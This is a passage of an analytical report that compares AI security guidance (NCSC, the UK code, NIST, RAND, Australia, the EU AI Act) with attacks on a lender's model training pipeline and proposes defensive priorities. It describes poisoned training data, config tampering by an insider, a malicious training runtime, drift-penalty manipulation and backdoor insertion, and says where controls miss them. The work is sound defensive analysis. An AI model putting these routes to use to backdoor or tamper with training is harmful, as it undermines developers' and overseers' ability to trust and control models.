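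Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to carry out the code. The government commissioned the guide, and officials from the government and the NCSC reviewed it. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code, followed by a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. National standards bodies across Europe adopt such standards, but companies have to follow them only if a law or contract requires it.

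### NIST's supplement for AI developers

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds advice on AI to NIST's general framework for secure software. The advice is voluntary for companies and covers the work from collecting data to evaluating a model, but not deployment or operation.

Developers should analyse their data for signs of poisoning, protect it from unauthorised changes, and record which parts have unknown provenance. Their threat models should include poisoned data, stolen weights and misconfigured data pipelines. They should also verify the integrity, provenance and security of any external component before using it. These components include adapters, configuration parameters and reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

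The profile also has the clearest provision on settings, a high-priority task to "protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification". "Configuration parameter data" very likely includes hyperparameters, because the task lists weights separately and the introduction also warns about tampering with "other training parameters". The term is ambiguous, though, because the introduction gives model weights as an example of configuration parameters.

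Booth and colleagues recommend storing these parameters apart from the training data, restricting access to them and continuously monitoring their integrity. They also suggest hashes, digital signatures and approval by more than one person, but only for weights. A lender that followed the wording exactly might sign its finished model and leave its configuration file unsigned. In another task, they do ask developers to limit access to "configuration-as-code", which would include that file.

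### RAND's guide and Australia's supply-chain advice

In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) advise developers, security experts and policy staff, and provide a tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. They don't intend the guide to replace compliance frameworks. RAND recommends hashing and signing datasets and model code, and testing trust boundaries with simulated attacks.

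None of the five controls on RAND's page about training mentions hyperparameters. The fuller lists in the guide's Appendix B give much more space to weights than to hyperparameters. RAND's *Deploy* has 19 controls for weights, from encryption to badges and guards, but none protects the training recipe that produced them. Two controls elsewhere in the guide are more useful. RAND's *Operate* includes documenting and reviewing all changes to training datasets, model code and configurations, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include role-based limits on who may start or modify training. The control on reviewing changes is in a list about integrating AI into a company's internal products, so a team that reads only the page on training will miss it.

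The Australian Cyber Security Centre's October 2025 guidance covers AI supply chains, meaning the data, models, software, hardware and services that an organisation gets from others. It complements the data-security guidance the agency co-wrote in May 2025. The October guidance is relevant to the lender's base model, packages and labelling contractors, but its focus on suppliers makes it less useful for settings the lender chooses itself.

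### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law among these documents, and most of its security duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage how they collect, label and clean data, know where the data came from, and look for bias and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These requirements are mainly about quality, so the criminal's 12 correctly labelled questions would probably satisfy them.

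Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers also need measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention hyperparameters, and an employee with permission to edit the configuration may not count as an unauthorised third party. Separate rules on technical documentation require providers to describe their training methods and main design choices, so some record of how the model was trained should exist.

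These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

The lender's model probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. If the lender reused the model to help decide who gets a loan, Articles 10 and 15 would apply. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

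Several bodies are preparing more detailed standards. NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and has been adapting its general list of security controls to AI systems. The international body ISO has been working on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a cybersecurity standard to support the AI Act. The European standard could have the most effect, because under the Act a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

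### The documents compared

| Document | Whom it binds | Data | Threat modelling | Components | Hyperparameters or configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC's principles | Nobody | Version control, vetted annotators | High-level model, refined during development | Trusted sources, bill of materials | No provision on training settings |
| 2023 international guidelines | Nobody | Document the sources | Yes | Check suppliers | Hyperparameters named as a design choice |
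| UK government's code | Nobody | Document public data, with address and time | Yes, including poisoning | Risk assessment, fresh evaluation, published hashes | Threat-model risks from changed settings; keep an audit log |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Based on the UK code | Based on the UK code | Based on the UK code | Based on the UK code |
| Booth and colleagues' profile for NIST | No company | Analyse for poisoning, track provenance | Yes, including misconfigured pipelines | Verify integrity, provenance and security | Protect "configuration parameter data" |
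| Australia's supply-chain guidance | Nobody | Data from suppliers | Supply-chain risks | Main subject | Little bearing on the lender's own settings |
| Hodgson and colleagues' guide | Nobody | Hash and sign datasets | Tool selects controls by risk | Hash and sign code | Review configuration changes; limit who can modify training |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Known origin, quality and bias checks | No method named; Article 9 requires risk management | Measures against poisoned pre-trained components | No provision |

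### Where the provisions miss the attacks

The guidance fits package attacks best. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the security of development tools and watching for plaintext secrets, and suggest separating environments. A team that did all this would be much harder to attack the way LiteLLM was attacked. The guidance is weakest on version pinning, since their profile suggests only that developers consider recording the versions of their build tools.

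The documents help more with investigating poisoned data than with preventing it. The UK government admits that poisoning is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". If the lender recorded the source of each message, it could trace the criminal's 12 questions once somebody was suspicious. None of the provisions above would have led the lender to its payee cap, which it found by starting from the fraud it wanted to prevent.

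Some of the advice on models calls for more than anyone can deliver. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all AI models for backdoors. The lender can comply by buying a scanner, but backdoor detection is unreliable on large models. Re-running evaluations, as the UK government requires, would also miss a backdoor in the base model unless a test happened to include the trigger.

The wording of NIST's profile and Article 15 fits the accomplice poorly, because both concern unauthorised access or people and the accomplice has permission to edit the file. RAND's review of configuration changes works better here because it covers authorised changes. A second person would see the new source weight of 100 and would stop the attack if they understood the setting.

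A changed library default gets past a reviewer because there is no edit to review. NIST's general framework has a practice on secure default settings, but it covers the defaults a developer gives its own users, and Booth and colleagues add no AI recommendations to it. They do recommend tracking which training libraries went into a model, and the lender could use that record after a bad run to find out that the library had changed. A changed default arguably counts as an updated setting under the UK code, but somebody has to notice it before they can assess the risk. No provision above calls for reading the values back from the running optimiser, which would catch the change before the first training step.

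NCSC comes closest to describing a malicious runtime. It warns that an attacker can exploit "the model compiler", the software that converts a model into instructions for particular hardware, and it cites research on backdoors inserted at this point. It recommends buying from trusted suppliers and following general supply-chain guidance. The NIST profile goes further by adding a high-priority task to monitor how software behaves during development. This could catch ordinary malware that sends stolen data over the network, but it would probably miss AiSpy, which doesn't send data that way. None of the provisions above include the defence that AiSpy's creators suggest, which is to repeat some training steps on independent software. The NIST profile also doesn't cover a runtime that alters answers after release, because the profile stops before deployment.

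The guidance only partly covers reinforcement learning. NCSC excludes it, while Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from other models and data. That protects the program that assigns the scores, but an attacker can lower the drift penalty without changing that program. Against this attack, the lender would have to rely on the general task about configuration parameters.

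### Does following the guidance reduce incidents?

No study appears to have compared pipelines that follow these documents with similar ones that don't. The documents rest on expert judgement, known attacks and consultation. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed the plan for a code and a standard, and that 83% to 90% supported each principle, but these figures measure approval rather than effectiveness. RAND ranks its controls by how much risk they could reduce, but it calculated the ranking from a weighted sum of the threats on two published lists and presents it as a starting point.

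A fair comparison would need many organisations. If 2% of teams had an incident each year and following the guidance halved that, a one-year study would need about 2,300 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also miss backdoors that nobody noticed. Teams with better logs would probably find more incidents, which could make the guidance look harmful.

The best evidence comes from individual attacks. Fixed package versions kept the malware out of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which shows that this control worked against one attack, but not what a whole framework achieves. The attackers got in through a security scanner, so adding security tools carelessly can also add risk.

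### For and against checklists

NCSC and Booth and colleagues both state that their documents aren't checklists. Pipelines differ, and a fixed list would make the lender spend money on threats it doesn't face. The lender could also tick an item without having an effective control. For example, RAND recommends differential privacy, and the lender could tick that item with privacy noise of 20, 10 or 0.1. It approved only the value of 20, and noise of 0.1 would give customers almost no protection. Even with every item ticked, the lender wouldn't have had the name-swap test, because that test comes from its own business.

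The attacks in this field have mostly succeeded through lapses that a checklist would catch, such as Ultralytics' old access token, MLflow's default password and LiteLLM's unpinned scanner. Someone without security training can check for each of these in minutes, and a checklist also reminds experts, who can forget. A customer can also put a checklist in a contract and check that it was followed, which is hard to do with a principle such as "design for security".

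The case for checklists seems stronger for ordinary software controls, where the right answer is nearly the same for everyone. It is weak for data, hyperparameters and release tests, where the lender has to decide what would count as a disaster. A checklist can still include questions about whether the team has made that decision and who made it.

### An order of work for a small team

The lender can't do everything at once. This order puts cheap protection against known attacks first, then the work that takes more thought.

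1. Replace default passwords, revoke old tokens and close unused accounts. Thieves have already used stolen credentials in real attacks, and one login may open the dataset, the tracker and the release system together.
2. Lock packages by hash, add a cooldown and refuse pickle files. Criminals already use this route, and the lender doesn't need to know anything about its own threats to block it.
3. Start recording every training run, with its dataset manifest, complete settings and software versions, and keep the data. The lender can't reconstruct any of this later, so every unrecorded run is a permanent gap.
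4. Draw the pipeline, pick one bad outcome and trace the routes to it. The first three steps make sense whatever the drawing shows, but from here on the lender needs it to choose well.
5. Write a test for that outcome and make releases depend on it. For the lender this is the name-swap test, which blocks more routes than any of its other controls. The signed release comes with it, since the test is worthless if someone can swap the model afterwards.
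6. Require a second approval for settings, enforce ranges and read the values back. This comes after the release test because it covers fewer routes, but it protects properties such as privacy that the test can't see.
7. Measure the privacy noise from outside the training software, if the lender makes promises about privacy. It takes more engineering than the other steps, and a team with no such promise can skip it.
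8. Match the results to the UK code or whichever document a customer asks about. By now most of the evidence exists, and the exercise will show up gaps. Doing it first would produce paperwork about controls that the lender doesn't have.

### An order of work for a frontier developer

A company that trains the most capable models should already have the basics in place. It faces better attackers, has far more staff with access, and writes much of its own training software. Its order of priorities is different because some of its losses are irreversible and it can afford checks that the lender can't.

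1. Restrict who can copy the weights. A company can retrain a damaged model, but it can't recall a stolen one. RAND's 19 controls are a good starting list.
2. Separate the power to edit a release run from the power to launch it, and apply the same rule to AI agents that write code or start jobs. With hundreds of people and programs involved, the company should assume that at least one account is hostile or hijacked.
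3. Build the runtime, compilers and training libraries from reviewed source code, and repeat a random sample of training steps on independent software. The official guidance is thinnest here, and one malicious extension could affect every model the company trains.
4. Read back every setting during training, including the drift penalty and the version of the reward model. A long run can waste a great deal of money before anyone notices a fault, and a weaker safeguard may never show up in the scores.
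5. Control which sources can enter the training data, and keep each snapshot. Nobody can read enough of a web-scale dataset to find 250 documents, and the company will need the snapshot if a backdoor comes to light. This step can run alongside the previous two, since different teams do the work.
6. Limit who knows the whole recipe. RAND describes five security levels for protecting know-how of this kind, matched to five levels of attacker, and points out that it is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The protection will always leak a little, so it comes after controls that can work fully.
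7. Let outsiders verify part of the training, by repeating some steps or checking hardware attestations. The earlier steps protect the company from other people. Governments and customers also need some protection from the company's own mistakes and false claims, but an outside check is worth little until the records it relies on are sound.
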